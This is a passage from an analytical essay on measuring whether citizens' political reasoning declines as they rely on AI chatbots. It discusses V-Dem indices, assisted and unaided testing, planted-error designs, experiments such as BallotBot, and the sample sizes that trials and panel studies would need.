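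Experts' use of AI could create another shared error. Suppose that three of a country's five experts asked the same chatbot how to rate its politicians and copied the answer. Their ratings would agree closely, which would tend to raise their estimated reliability and give them more weight in the statistical model. The published uncertainty could then shrink even though the ratings had become less independent.

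### Politicians' behaviour and citizens' abilities

Even perfectly accurate ratings would mostly describe elites. In the running example of heavy AI use, citizens' average skill falls by 0.04 standard deviations. Four of the five questions wouldn't detect this decline. The fifth might, but only if public discussion changed enough for experts to choose a different answer. People who had lost some skill might still talk about politics as much as before.

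Norway has the highest deliberative score in the world, yet its students' scores on the international civics test fell by 35 points between 2016 and 2022. Both measurements could be right, since Norwegian politicians may argue as carefully as ever while schoolchildren know less about how politics works. The decline among students might take decades to affect the people V-Dem's experts rate, if it ever does.

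The score can also fall without any change in citizens. Slovakia scores 0.37 and Czechia 0.81. The two countries were one state until 1993, so their people probably do not differ that much in their ability to reason about politics. Their leaders' conduct is a more plausible explanation, and a single election can change those leaders.

V-Dem's broader indices show how fast this can happen. The V-Dem Institute's *Release statement for version 16 of the V-Dem dataset* reports that the American liberal democracy score fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, the largest one-year fall in the country's history. Over the same period, the share of Americans who could name the three branches of government rose from 65% to 70%. The liberal democracy index doesn't measure deliberation, but it also depends heavily on what leaders do.

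Researchers interested in deliberation should also be careful about which index they use. V-Dem publishes a deliberative democracy index as well as the deliberative component described here. With P for the electoral democracy score and D for the deliberative component, Coppedge and colleagues calculate it as

0.25 × P^1.585 + 0.25 × D + 0.5 × P^1.585 × D

The American electoral score fell from 0.84 to 0.74 in 2025. If D had been 0.61 in both years, the deliberative democracy index would have fallen from 0.57 to 0.50 even though deliberation hadn't changed.

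If politicians let chatbots draft their speeches, the component and the scores of coded debates could both rise without politicians or voters getting any better at reasoning.

### Measuring deliberation beyond the elite

Fleuß, Helbig and Schaal (2018), in *Four Parameters for Measuring Democratic Deliberation*, similarly object that V-Dem's index is presented as covering deliberation at all levels, but its questions are mostly about formal deliberation among elites. They want a measure of the whole system, including everyday conversations and how arguments pass between the public, the media and parliament. A parliament might, for instance, debate well but ignore the public's objections.

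Fleuß and colleagues set out four choices that anyone building such a measure has to make: a theory of democracy, a definition of deliberation, the places where deliberation counts, and a rule for combining the scores from those places. They don't produce scores themselves. The combining rule greatly affects how visible a decline among citizens would be. For example, if parliament scores 0.9 and public discussion falls from 0.3 to 0.2 (invented numbers), the average of the two falls by 8%, from 0.60 to 0.55, while their product falls by a third, from 0.27 to 0.18. Fleuß and colleagues criticize V-Dem's index for adding up its questions, because a sum can't show how one part of the system affects another.

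The data are a bigger obstacle than the formula. Nobody rates everyday political conversation in 179 countries, so a global measure would have to rely largely on existing figures, such as those on participation and freedom. In V-Dem's data, Norway, the United States and Slovakia all score 0.64 or 0.65 on participation, but their deliberative scores are 0.99, 0.61 and 0.37, respectively. An index built mainly from participation data would rate the three as nearly equal.

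Such an index would focus more on citizens than V-Dem's does, but it would measure their opportunities to deliberate rather than how well they do so. A country with free speech, active associations and frequent referendums would score well even if most voters took their arguments from a chatbot. V-Dem could ask its experts how well ordinary people reason, but they have no special access to private conversations. They would probably rely on polls and test results that researchers can already use directly.

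## Testing people with or without AI assistance

For most of the instruments described so far, help from AI counts as contamination. But people will have chatbots when they decide how to vote or answer a neighbour's argument, so it isn't obvious that a test should exclude chatbots. Scores with and without AI assistance measure different things, and the most informative design collects both from the same people.

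### The case for unaided tests

When people take a test with AI assistance, their scores partly measure the AI. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed the answers of 667 people to multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. People working alone got 55.5% right, while GPT-4o alone got 71%. Someone who copied GPT-4o's answers would therefore have scored higher than the average person working alone.

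Voters also need to be able to check what a chatbot tells them, refuse its advice and switch to a better chatbot. Suppose a company slants its chatbot's answers about a rent cap. A voter who can't weigh the arguments without help may never notice, and an assisted test won't reveal this weakness if the chatbot in the test gives sound answers.

A supporter of assisted tests can reply that researchers should then test whether people can check a chatbot's answers, which an unaided test doesn't do. Riedl and Weidmann's results support this. They estimated each person's ability with and without AI separately, and the two correlated at 0.64 where they could measure unaided ability most precisely. Unaided ability therefore explained less than half of the variation in ability with AI. So an unaided score is a poor substitute for a test of how people use AI, though it still shows what they could do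 without it.

### The case for assisted tests

Checking a fact before arguing about it has long been a sensible civic habit, although most survey researchers count looking things up as cheating, as Graham (2025) notes in *How to Deal with Cheating in Online Surveys*. An unaided score measures how people perform in a situation they may rarely face.

The philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, give a deeper reason to test people with their tools. They imagine Inga, who remembers that a museum is on 53rd Street, and Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and looks up the address in a notebook he always carries. The notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga. They argue that something outside the head is part of a person's thinking if it does a job we would call thinking if it were done in the head. On this view, testing Otto without his notebook would be a bit like testing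 Inga while she was drunk.

Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's case convincing. He consults the notebook whenever it is relevant, he can get at it easily, he automatically accepts what he reads there, and he consciously accepted the information when he wrote it down. They say it is debatable whether the last feature is necessary. A heavy user's chatbot clearly has the first two features. But the user usually hasn't considered its opinion on a new ballot measure before, let alone accepted it.

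Automatic acceptance is the bigger difficulty. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that generative AI fails the test because people shouldn't automatically endorse what it produces. If the test requires automatic acceptance, a chatbot qualifies best as part of a voter's mind when the voter believes everything it says, which is the opposite of what self-government needs. According to *Doom Researching* (2026), Clark has since called for "extended cognitive hygiene", meaning critical habits for deciding what to hand over to AI. Researchers would still have to test whether people have those habits.

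Unaided tests are still worthwhile even if the extended mind view is right. Clark and Chalmers accept that the brain's set of portable resources is "of interest in its own right". They also suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. If chatbots are part of voters' minds, a company that updates its chatbot changes millions of minds at once, which is a good reason to test what voters can do without it.

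### What happened with calculators

Maths examiners have faced a simpler version of this dispute. The SAT, an American college admissions test, began allowing calculators in 1994, according to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026). Researchers at its testing company then had to check whether calculators changed the difficulty of old questions and how scores on different versions of the test correspond. *Optional Use of Calculators on a Mathematical Test* (Dorans and Lawrence, 1994) studied both effects. The National Center for Education Statistics sorts the maths questions in the National Assessment of Educational Progress into "inactive", "neutral" and "active", depending on whether a calculator is no use, optional or close to essential.

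Other examiners split the test into parts with and without a calculator. For England's main maths exam for 16-year-olds, Ofqual's *GCSE Subject Level Conditions and Requirements for Mathematics* (2017) required exam boards to reserve 33% to 50% of the marks for work without a calculator. The SAT also had a 25-minute section without calculators, described in College Board's *Spring 2022 Digital SAT School Day Accommodated Testing Manual* (2022). The current digital version allows calculators throughout the maths section, according to the College Board, so it no longer measures what students can do without one.

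The best evidence on trends comes from NAEP's long-running maths test. Nine-year-olds answered ten arithmetic questions without calculators, and a random subsample answered the same questions with calculators available. *Computation Skills, Calculators, and Achievement Gaps* (Loveless, 2004) compares the results. The 1982 and 1990 scores below are derived from the changes it reports.

| Correct answers | 1982 | 1990 | 1999 |
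|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator available | 81% | 83% | 85% |
| No calculator | 52% | 59% | 57% |
| Difference (percentage points) | 29 | 24 | 28 |

In the 1990s, children's arithmetic scores rose with calculators and fell without them. This was true for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division separately. Anyone who saw only the scores with calculators would have concluded that children were steadily getting better at arithmetic. Over the same decade, the gap between Black and white children widened by 3.1 points without calculators but narrowed by 4.1 points with them.

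These changes are about two points on ten questions, and Loveless calls the findings suggestive. Nobody recorded whether the children used the calculators. He thinks the most likely reason for the rise is that the children had become better at using calculators, and he offers several possible reasons for the fall, including new curricula that put less weight on arithmetic. Experiments provide little evidence that calculators themselves caused the fall. In 15 studies that tested computation without calculators, students who had learned with them did about as well as other students, although few studies of this kind covered children as young as nine. In 13 studies that allowed calculators in the final test, students who had learned with them scored 0.43 standard deviations higher than other students.

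### A tool that can do the whole task

Peh and colleagues point out that a calculator doesn't decide what to compute. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) similarly distinguishes calculators and search engines, which changed what people had to reason with, from generative AI, which takes over part of the reasoning. A maths examiner can let students use calculators for arithmetic and still test problem-solving. It is much harder to find a civic question that a chatbot can help with a little but can't answer completely.

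Peh and colleagues, who are developing a commercial test of how well people work with AI, ran about 700 simulations. In most of them, the simulated candidate only pasted the task into an AI system and submitted the reply. Familiar ways of making a task harder often made no difference. For example, when two figures in the materials conflicted, the model detected the conflict in all ten runs.

They call the success rate of the best effortless strategy the "AI floor". If everyone who has the skill passes and everyone else copies, then

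assisted score = c + (1 − c) × unaided score

where c is the floor. Suppose c is 0.9 and the share of people who can do the task unaided falls from 60% to 54%. The assisted score falls from 96% to 95.4%, so a six-point loss looks like a loss of 0.6 points. Even with a floor of only 0.5, a question yields just a third of the usual information about people whose ability matches its difficulty, so the test needs three times as many questions.

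A better model also raises the assisted score when people's own ability hasn't changed. If 60% of people can do the task unaided in both years, and a new model raises the assisted success rate of the other 40% from 70% to 90%, the overall assisted score goes from 88% to 96%.

Real people don't all copy when they are stuck, and Peh and colleagues acknowledge that their formula is a simplification. In Riedl and Weidmann's data, GPT-4o scored 32 points higher than the weaker Llama-3.1-8B when each worked alone, but it improved people's scores by only 8 points more (24 against 16), and the uncertainty ranges overlap. People evidently contributed something themselves, but if changing the model shifted scores by 8 points, that would still be enough to hide the declines researchers are looking for.

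### Two scores from the same people

In the two-score design, each person takes two matched forms of a test, one with AI and one without. Researchers randomize which form each person takes with AI and whether the assisted or unaided part comes first. This makes four groups, and differences in difficulty, practice and tiredness average out across them. In Riedl and Weidmann's data, the AI part always came second, so they used a second unaided round from other participants to check that practice didn't explain the improvement.

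The gain from assistance is the assisted score minus the unaided score. Because the order of the two parts is random, researchers can also check whether using AI makes people try less hard immediately afterwards, as Liu and colleagues' fraction experiments suggested. They would compare the unaided scores of people who took the unaided part first with those of people who took it second. If these differ, the scores of those who took it first are the cleaner baseline.

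Studies should report scores with and without AI, not only the gain. Someone who gets 95% alone can gain at most five points, and Riedl and Weidmann found that people with less ability gained more. A rising gain can therefore mean that people are using AI better or that they are getting worse without it.

The design still needs large samples. If the two scores correlate at 0.5, the gain varies between people as much as a single score does, so a change in the average gain is just as hard to detect. If only the unaided score fell in the running example, a survey of 2,000 people per round would again have about a one in four chance of detecting the change.

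### Planting wrong answers

Neither score shows directly whether people can tell when a chatbot is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses a definition of this ability from earlier research: telling correct AI advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. To measure it, researchers plant wrong answers among right ones and record two rates:

catch rate = wrong answers rejected / wrong answers shown

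false alarm rate = right answers rejected / right answers shown

Suppose a voter gets eight replies about a rent cap, three of them wrong. She rejects two of the wrong ones and one of the right ones, so her catch rate is 67% and her false alarm rate is 20%. Researchers can combine the two rates with the discernment formula used for headlines. The formula doesn't work when either rate is 0% or 100%, which is common with so few errors, so Peh and colleagues recommend adding a half to the number caught and one to the number shown. Catching three out of three then becomes 3.5 out of 4, or 87.5%.

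*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) planted errors in three of five AI-assisted writing projects and scored how often people accepted faulty work or rejected good work. People generally judged the projects with errors less accurately, which suggests that approving good work is easier than noticing faults.

How the AI gives its advice seems to matter a lot. Riedl and Weidmann also analysed an experiment with 1,621 people, where those in the AI conditions saw fixed recommendations they couldn't discuss. On every question the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people alone. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), seeing a model's two best answers helped people where the model was right but made no meaningful difference where it was wrong. In Riedl and Weidmann's main data, by contrast, people could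 converse with the AI, and they improved even on questions it couldn't solve alone. The tasks differed, so conversation may not fully explain the difference in results. Fixed replies are the easiest to repeat, but a test that uses them could underestimate how well people catch errors when they can converse with the AI.

Planting errors in a live conversation is possible but awkward. When Peh and colleagues told their model to state a falsehood about a candidate's materials, it refused, so they now use software to insert errors into its replies. They also found that the model corrected every error in a draft when it had the source. A test-taker with a second chatbot could therefore pass the test without judging anything. The organizers would have to block other AI systems, even though asking a second chatbot can be a sensible check outside the test.

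### Four ways the scores can move

The numbers in this table are invented. The first row shows results from the initial round of testing, and the other rows show possible results ten years later.

| | Unaided | Assisted | Gain | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 60 | 75 | 15 | 50% |
| People have become more capable | 66 | 80 | 14 | 58% |
| Only the AI has improved | 60 | 82 | 22 | 50% |
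| Dependence has grown | 52 | 82 | 30 | 38% |
| People do worse with or without AI | 52 | 69 | 17 | 40% |

The assisted score is 82 both when only the AI has improved and when people have become dependent on it. A researcher with that score alone would report the same progress in both cases. The unaided score is 52 in each of the last two rows, although in one of them people with AI are doing better than ever and in the other they are doing worse. (False alarms are assumed to be constant, so a change in errors caught is a change in discernment.)

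Growing dependence matters most because it is hard to notice in daily life. People's letters, arguments and answers improve, and their loss of skill shows only when the chatbot is wrong, slanted or unavailable. *Synthetic Fluency and Epistemic Offloading in Undergraduate Mathematics* (2025) argues that students can look capable on unsupervised homework but fall back to their unaided level in supervised exams. The arithmetic scores of the 1990s followed the same pattern, as did the Chinese students' homework and exam scores in the study by Strömberg and colleagues.

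If unaided scores fell but people still caught half of the planted errors, the loss would be less worrying, because they might have given up a skill they no longer needed, like navigating by the stars.

### Running both kinds of test

For the unaided part, people need to sit in a supervised room with locked devices, and supervisors now have to look out for smart glasses and watches as well as phones.

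Unlike a locked device, oral questioning can test whether people can explain, without AI, an argument they wrote with it. Peh and colleagues do this with short questions about the person's own work, and give credit for describing it correctly even if the work is wrong. They cite research on programming students in which about a third struggled to explain code they had submitted, including many whose code passed every test. For a civic test, the examiner could ask which of the person's reasons would fail if a rent cap didn't discourage building. But interviews take time and favour fluent speakers, and their results depend on how strict the examiner is.

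In the assisted part, everyone should use the same model version, and researchers should log the version, instructions and replies. Peh and colleagues treat any change of model as a new form of the test, which researchers must link to the old one. Small changes to a task can matter too. When Peh and colleagues added six facts to one task, the model made a characteristic mistake in four out of ten runs, down from nine out of ten.

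An AI model kept fixed across rounds soon becomes dated, as a stored set of replies does, but replacing it with a current one changes the scores. Researchers could use both models for one round, assigning people to the old or new one at random. The difference between the two groups' average scores would estimate how much of the change in assisted scores came from the model. This works only if researchers can still run the old model, so they have good reason to choose one they can store themselves.

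### What testing bodies have decided

Exam regulators have mostly defended unaided work. In December 2025, England's exam regulator proposed a limited introduction of on-screen exams (Ofqual, 2025). Students would not be allowed to use their own devices, and subjects with more than 100,000 entries would stay on paper for now. Ofqual said pen and paper would remain central to most exams. In June 2026, it was still analysing responses to the proposal.

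Coursework is harder to protect from AI. In July, Dyson (2026) reported in *More 'scrutiny' of coursework plans to protect exams from AI* that Ofqual would examine plans for written coursework in reformed qualifications much more closely. Ofqual followed in November with its *Letter to awarding organisations about artificial intelligence in non-exam assessments* (2026). Students who don't disclose AI help with coursework could lose a whole qualification, according to Tes' *Ofqual* (2026). Exam boards must also train supervisors to spot wearable technology before the summer 2027 exams (Tes, *Exam boards race to train staff to stop cheating using wearable tech*, 2026).

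International testing bodies are adding questions about using AI to ICILS in 2028 and PISA in 2029, but the results won't include matched scores for the same tasks done without AI. England's proposals wouldn't provide a comparison either, because the on-screen and paper versions would be separate qualifications with different questions.

NAEP's calculator experiment suggests a cheap way to begin. A national civics test could give a random subsample of students a fixed chatbot for a few of its regular questions and leave their answers out of the official average. This would show whether average scores with and without AI were moving apart, but not which individuals had become dependent on it, because different students would answer under each condition.

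## Experiments and panel studies of reliance on AI

A national test can show that scores have fallen, but finding out whether AI caused the fall requires an experiment or a study that follows the same people over time. The experiments so far suggest that people learn about politics roughly as well from a chatbot as from a web search. None of them tests whether relying on a chatbot for months weakens people's political judgment. The best evidence that people lose skills when they rely on AI comes from maths classes and hospitals.

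### How many people ask AI about politics

For *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,499 UK adults in the four days after the July 2024 general election. About 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of eligible voters, had asked a chatbot about politics or current affairs in the previous four weeks. But when the same survey listed AI chatbots next to television and newspapers as sources of political information, only 9% of people chose them.

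American figures vary even more. In March 2026, Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* found that 56% of adults never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics, so up to 44% did. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* on a September AP-NORC poll in which 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. A few weeks later, Van Green (2026) reported in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* that 8% were using chatbots for election information.

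Using a chatbot to learn about a candidate differs from letting it choose one. In the AP-NORC poll, 10% had used AI or planned to use it to decide whom to vote for. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) reports that 40% of those users, or about 3% of all adults, had asked for suggestions on how to choose.

A researcher who used one of these questions to separate users from non-users could therefore count five times as many users as with another. Recording what people actually do would be better. Researchers still have non-users to compare with. In February 2026, 51% of American adults didn't use chatbots at all and 24% used them daily, according to Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily*.

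### Chatbots compared with search engines and voter guides

Luettgau and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, also ran trials with 2,858 people, of whom 1,147 took part in a comparison between chatbots and web search. This group rated their agreement with 16 statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid policy, half true and half false. They then researched two of the four topics with either a chatbot or a search engine, and rated the statements again.

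Doing research made people believe true statements more and false ones less, by 0.26 units on the scale of the researchers' statistical model. The estimated advantage of chatbots over search was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. The researchers had decided in advance to treat differences of up to 0.05 as negligible, but the interval extends past that on both sides. A chatbot could be about a third less effective than a search engine or about 50% more effective, so the data don't establish the title's claim that the two are equally effective. Chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes, compared with 20 for search users.

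The other 1,711 people all used GPT-4o. For some of them, the researchers had instructed it to be persuasive or to support whatever the user already believed. These instructions made no detectable difference to how well people told true statements from false ones.

In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher tested 1,463 California voters before the November 2024 election. They assigned each voter one of three ballot measures, including one on rent control. Half the voters got the state's official voter guide as a web page, and the other half got BallotBot, a chatbot that answered questions from the guide. The voters kept their source open during a five-question quiz and earned 20 cents for each correct answer.

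BallotBot users got 89% of questions right when the answers lay deep in the guide, compared with 76% for guide users, a difference of about half a standard deviation. The groups did not differ on basic questions. BallotBot users were also about half as likely to be highly certain of a wrong answer to the harder questions. But these scores measure performance with assistance, and people pasted in a quiz question in about a third of their exchanges with BallotBot.

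About a week later, 1,169 of the voters answered three more questions without either source. The BallotBot group scored 0.3 percentage points lower than the guide group, which averaged 66%. With a standard error of 1.7 points, the smallest difference the quiz could reliably detect was 4.8 points, or 0.16 standard deviations. So BallotBot's advantage had disappeared, and any harm was probably small.

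In the same survey, people explained how they intended to vote, and a language model rated their reasoning from 1 to 10. This comes closer to measuring deliberation than a factual quiz does. The BallotBot group scored 0.17 points lower, or 0.10 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The model's ratings correlated at 0.71 and 0.62 with those of two human raters, whose ratings correlated at 0.77 with each other. The measure therefore seems usable, and a larger trial should repeat it.

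In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey ran two nationally representative survey experiments in the United States, one on crime rates and one on vaccine safety. They randomly assigned people to ChatGPT, Google Search or no help. ChatGPT users learned more than people with no help. They did not learn substantively more than Google users, but they understood the material they had researched better.

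These trials are good evidence that chatbots can inform voters. They can't show whether reliance erodes skill, because people used the chatbot only briefly and no knowledge test came more than about a week later. In the British and Californian trials, the comparison group also had help, from a search engine or a guide, so comparing the groups wouldn't have revealed whether both had become slightly worse at thinking for themselves.

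### A month of judging news with a chatbot

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a withdrawal test, in which people who have been using AI are tested without it. The study held three sessions over four weeks with 67 people. In each session, they judged whether four news items were real or fake, discussed those items with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer, and then judged new items alone.

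The chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points while people could use it. When they judged new items alone immediately afterwards, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, a statistically significant drop. Nearly all of the drop was on fake items, while accuracy on real items held steady. If people had only become more trusting, their accuracy on real items should have risen, so their ability to tell real items from fake ones seems to have declined.

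However, tiredness or boredom could produce the same result. The chatbot conversations could run to nine rounds per item, and the study had no comparison group that did the sessions without a chatbot. Accuracy at the start of each session, before anyone had used the chatbot that day, is a better measure of lasting skill. It was 6.8 points lower in the last session than in the first, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 15.3 to a rise of 1.7. The study had too few people to reliably detect a fall of less than about 12 points in this measure.

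The result justifies repeating the study with a control group. It's weak evidence that people are losing the ability to judge news, and three sessions in a month is much less than the daily use people worry about.

### Lost skills in other fields

The best-known school experiment is a maths trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025), which *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarizes. Roughly 1,000 high school students practiced either with unrestricted access to GPT-4 or without it. Those with access did 48% better during practice but 17% worse on a later exam without AI. Liu and colleagues note that a version of the tutor designed to support learning reduced the harm. These students were learning new material, so the trial shows that they failed to gain a skill rather than lost one. The result probably carries over to teenagers who let a chatbot write their first arguments about politics,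 but it is much weaker evidence about a 50-year-old who has argued about politics for decades.

Not every experiment finds that AI lowers exam scores. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) describes a course on mathematical proofs in which 153 students were randomly assigned to get access to an AI support system earlier or later in the term. Earlier access raised homework scores by 2.6 points. On a midterm without AI, the earlier group averaged 70 and the later group 72, not a significant difference. But with about 76 students in each group, the comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more, which is more than twice the loss assumed in the running example of heavy AI use.

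Reading comprehension is closer to civic judgment than maths is, because a voter who has trouble following a long text will also have trouble with a ballot measure. In a third experiment, Liu and colleagues gave people five reading questions from practice material for a college admissions test, with or without an AI assistant, and then three more without it. People who had used the assistant got 76% of the final questions right, compared with 89% for the control group, a gap of 0.42 standard deviations. They also skipped 8% of the questions, compared with 1% for the control group. As in the fraction experiments, though, the gap may reflect only a brief drop in effort.

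Doctors provide the nearest evidence of people losing a skill they already had. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at several centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* reports that doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it afterwards. A relative fall of about a fifth among trained specialists is worrying, but this is a before-and-after comparison, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of it. Detecting adenomas also differs from political judgment, because endoscopists repeat one visual task many times and voters only occasionally reason about unfamiliar questions. The study makes it plausible that experienced adults can lose a skill through disuse, but it doesn't show how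 much political judgment they would lose.

### Comparing users with non-users

Many studies compare people who use AI with people who don't. For example, *Generative AI Usage and Exam Performance* (2024) used a detection program to identify students who had probably written case study essays with AI, and found that these students scored significantly lower on exams. Liu and colleagues describe most of the evidence on AI and critical thinking as correlational, citing Gerlich (2025) and a survey by Lee and colleagues (2025) in which knowledge workers reported putting less effort into critical thinking when using generative AI.

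People who find a task hard have more reason to ask for help, so weak skills may lead to AI use rather than result from it. If AI had no effect on anyone, but 60% of the less skilled half of the population and 40% of the more skilled half used it, users would still score about 0.32 standard deviations lower than non-users. That gap is larger than the 0.20 that Liu and colleagues found in their second fraction experiment.

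Selection can also make AI look beneficial. In the BallotBot trial, being randomly assigned to the chatbot made no difference to scores on the later quiz, but people who chose to go back to it during the week scored 9 percentage points higher than those who didn't. Those who went back were older and used traditional media more, and they may have been more interested.

Asking people whether their skills have changed is not a reliable way to measure the change. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, people who had played a round of a board game with AI help did not reliably outperform people who had never had help when both groups later played alone, but they rated their success in that unassisted round higher.

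Chat logs avoid some of the problems of self-reports because they record what people actually asked. Sharma and colleagues found that people delegated moral judgment in at most one in 1,000 conversations, and perhaps one in 10,000. These rates are low, but heavy users have a lot of conversations. Someone who has five a day has about 1,800 a year, so at those rates they would delegate a moral judgment between once every five years and twice a year. If 5% of such users did all the delegating, each of them would do it between 4 and 37 times a year.

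Researchers would need to link conversations to individuals to know which is closer to the truth. The logs would be most useful as a measure of exposure in a study that also tests people without AI.

### A trial that could detect a loss

A better study would randomly encourage some people to use a chatbot for political questions and others to avoid it, for at least six months. Everyone would take a supervised test without AI at the start and a matched version at the end. The test should include finding the flaw in an argument and answering an objection to one's own view, because a chatbot user could learn plenty of facts while losing practice at both. Adding a part in which participants can use AI, as in the two-score design, would show whether better use of the tool offset any loss.

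The researchers should repeat the withdrawal test a few weeks later, with people still avoiding AI. If the two groups' scores were equal again by then, the chatbot users had probably been out of practice or tried less hard in the first test. A remaining gap would be better evidence of a lasting loss. Paying people for correct answers and recording which questions they skip would also help separate effort from skill.

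The number of people needed in each group depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. If d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations, then

people per group = 2 × (2.8 / d)²

This is the formula for the minimum detectable change, solved for the sample size. Halving the difference quadruples the required sample, from about 1,570 people per group for a difference of 0.1 to about 6,270 for a difference of 0.05.

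The real numbers would be higher because some people will ignore the encouragement. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), randomly giving students access to AI raised the share who used ChatGPT by 60 percentage points. The researchers could check this in account records as well as students' reports. If encouragement changes use by 60 points, an effect of 0.1 among the people whose use changes becomes a difference of only 0.06 between the groups.

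Dropout further increases the required sample. BallotBot lost 20% of its participants within about a week and 38% by the survey after the election. A test at the start reduces the required sample, because researchers can adjust for differences that existed before the trial. If the starting and later tests correlate at 0.7, this adjustment cuts the required sample by about half.

| Effect of AI use (standard deviations) | People per group if everyone complies | If use differs by 60 points | With 30% dropout as well | After adjusting for the starting test |
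|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 390 | 1,090 | 1,560 | 790 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 4,360 | 6,220 | 3,170 |
| 0.05 | 6,270 | 17,420 | 24,890 | 12,690 |

The first row shows the loss assumed for heavy users in the running example. A trial could detect it with about 1,600 people in total, while a survey would need 9,800 in each round to detect the resulting fall in the population average. The trial needs fewer people because it recruits those whose AI use it can change, whereas the survey averages their loss over the whole population.

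Changing people's habits for six months would be the hardest part. A 60-point difference was possible with students on a learning task, but if the encouragement changed adults' use by only 30 points, every number in the last three columns would be four times as large. People who agree to give up chatbots for a payment may be the ones who depend on them least, so the trial could miss the effect on heavy users. Recruiting non-users as well and encouraging some of them to start would help.

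Avoiding AI completely is also becoming difficult, because people told to use only web search would still get some of their answers from AI overviews. A browser extension that hid the overviews would keep the difference in AI use between the groups larger, at least on people's own computers.

### Following the same people for years

A trial of six months or a year can't show what happens over a decade, or to someone who has used AI since childhood. For that, researchers need a panel study that tests the same people every year and records how much they use AI.

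Comparing people with their own earlier scores removes stable differences between them, such as schooling, and makes the results more precise. Suppose 400 members of a panel become heavy AI users between two rounds, and their scores in the two rounds correlate at 0.7. The smallest reliably detectable change in their average is then about 0.11 standard deviations, compared with 0.20 if each round had sampled a different 400 people. Comparing their change with that of 1,600 other members, to allow for whatever affected everyone, raises the minimum only to about 0.12.

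A panel still can't prove that AI caused a change. Someone who starts a demanding job may begin using a chatbot and stop reading the news in the same month. The order of events helps a little. If scores begin to fall before people take up AI, something else is probably responsible, or falling skill is leading them to AI. With annual tests, a year or two of results from before each person's habits changed would be enough for a rough check.

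Dropout could hide a decline. People who left the BallotBot study after the first survey averaged 35 years old, while those who stayed averaged 39. Younger people are also more likely to use AI chatbots for election information. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* reports that 11% of adults under 50 do so, compared with 4% of older adults. If a panel kept losing young, heavy users, researchers would gradually lose the people they most needed to follow.

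The cheapest option is to add a short test to an existing panel. Pew's panel, for instance, recruits people at random, which limits fake respondents. *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls* (Dimock, 2026) lists fake respondents among this year's main polling problems. But Pew's panelists mostly answer at home, and only about 3% of the people originally sampled answer a given survey, after refusals and dropout. Researchers could bring a few hundred randomly chosen members into supervised rooms each year to check the scores from home.

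### School bans as natural experiments

In September 2026, Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* that the two largest American school districts had announced bans on students' use of generative AI. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. Researchers could compare changes in scores in these two districts with those in similar districts without bans.

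The two bans probably won't produce clear evidence about civic skill. A school can't stop students from using a chatbot at home, so the bans may change total use very little. Suppose a ban cuts the share of heavy users from 40% to 30%, and heavy use lowers a student's civic skill by 0.2 standard deviations. The group averages would then differ by 0.02 standard deviations, and detecting that difference would take about 39,200 students per group even with simple random samples.

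There are also only two districts, a problem that more students wouldn't solve. If Los Angeles changed its history curriculum in the same year as the ban, nobody could separate the two effects. There is no good baseline either, because the national civics test ran in early 2026, before the bans, but its results are for the whole country. Reading and maths scores would be easier to compare and would show whether a ban affects learning in general, but not whether students had become better at judging a political argument.

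Because New York's ban has an age limit, researchers can also compare middle school students under the ban with high school students outside it. But students change schools at about that age, so a jump in scores then could have several causes.

The districts could learn much more from how they lift the bans. If Los Angeles ended its moratorium in randomly chosen schools first and tested students in all its schools a year later, it would have an experiment. But if it tested 50 students per school and a tenth of the variation in scores was between schools, it would need about 185 schools in each group to detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations. Testing students before the moratorium ended would reduce that number and give the district the baseline it lacks now.
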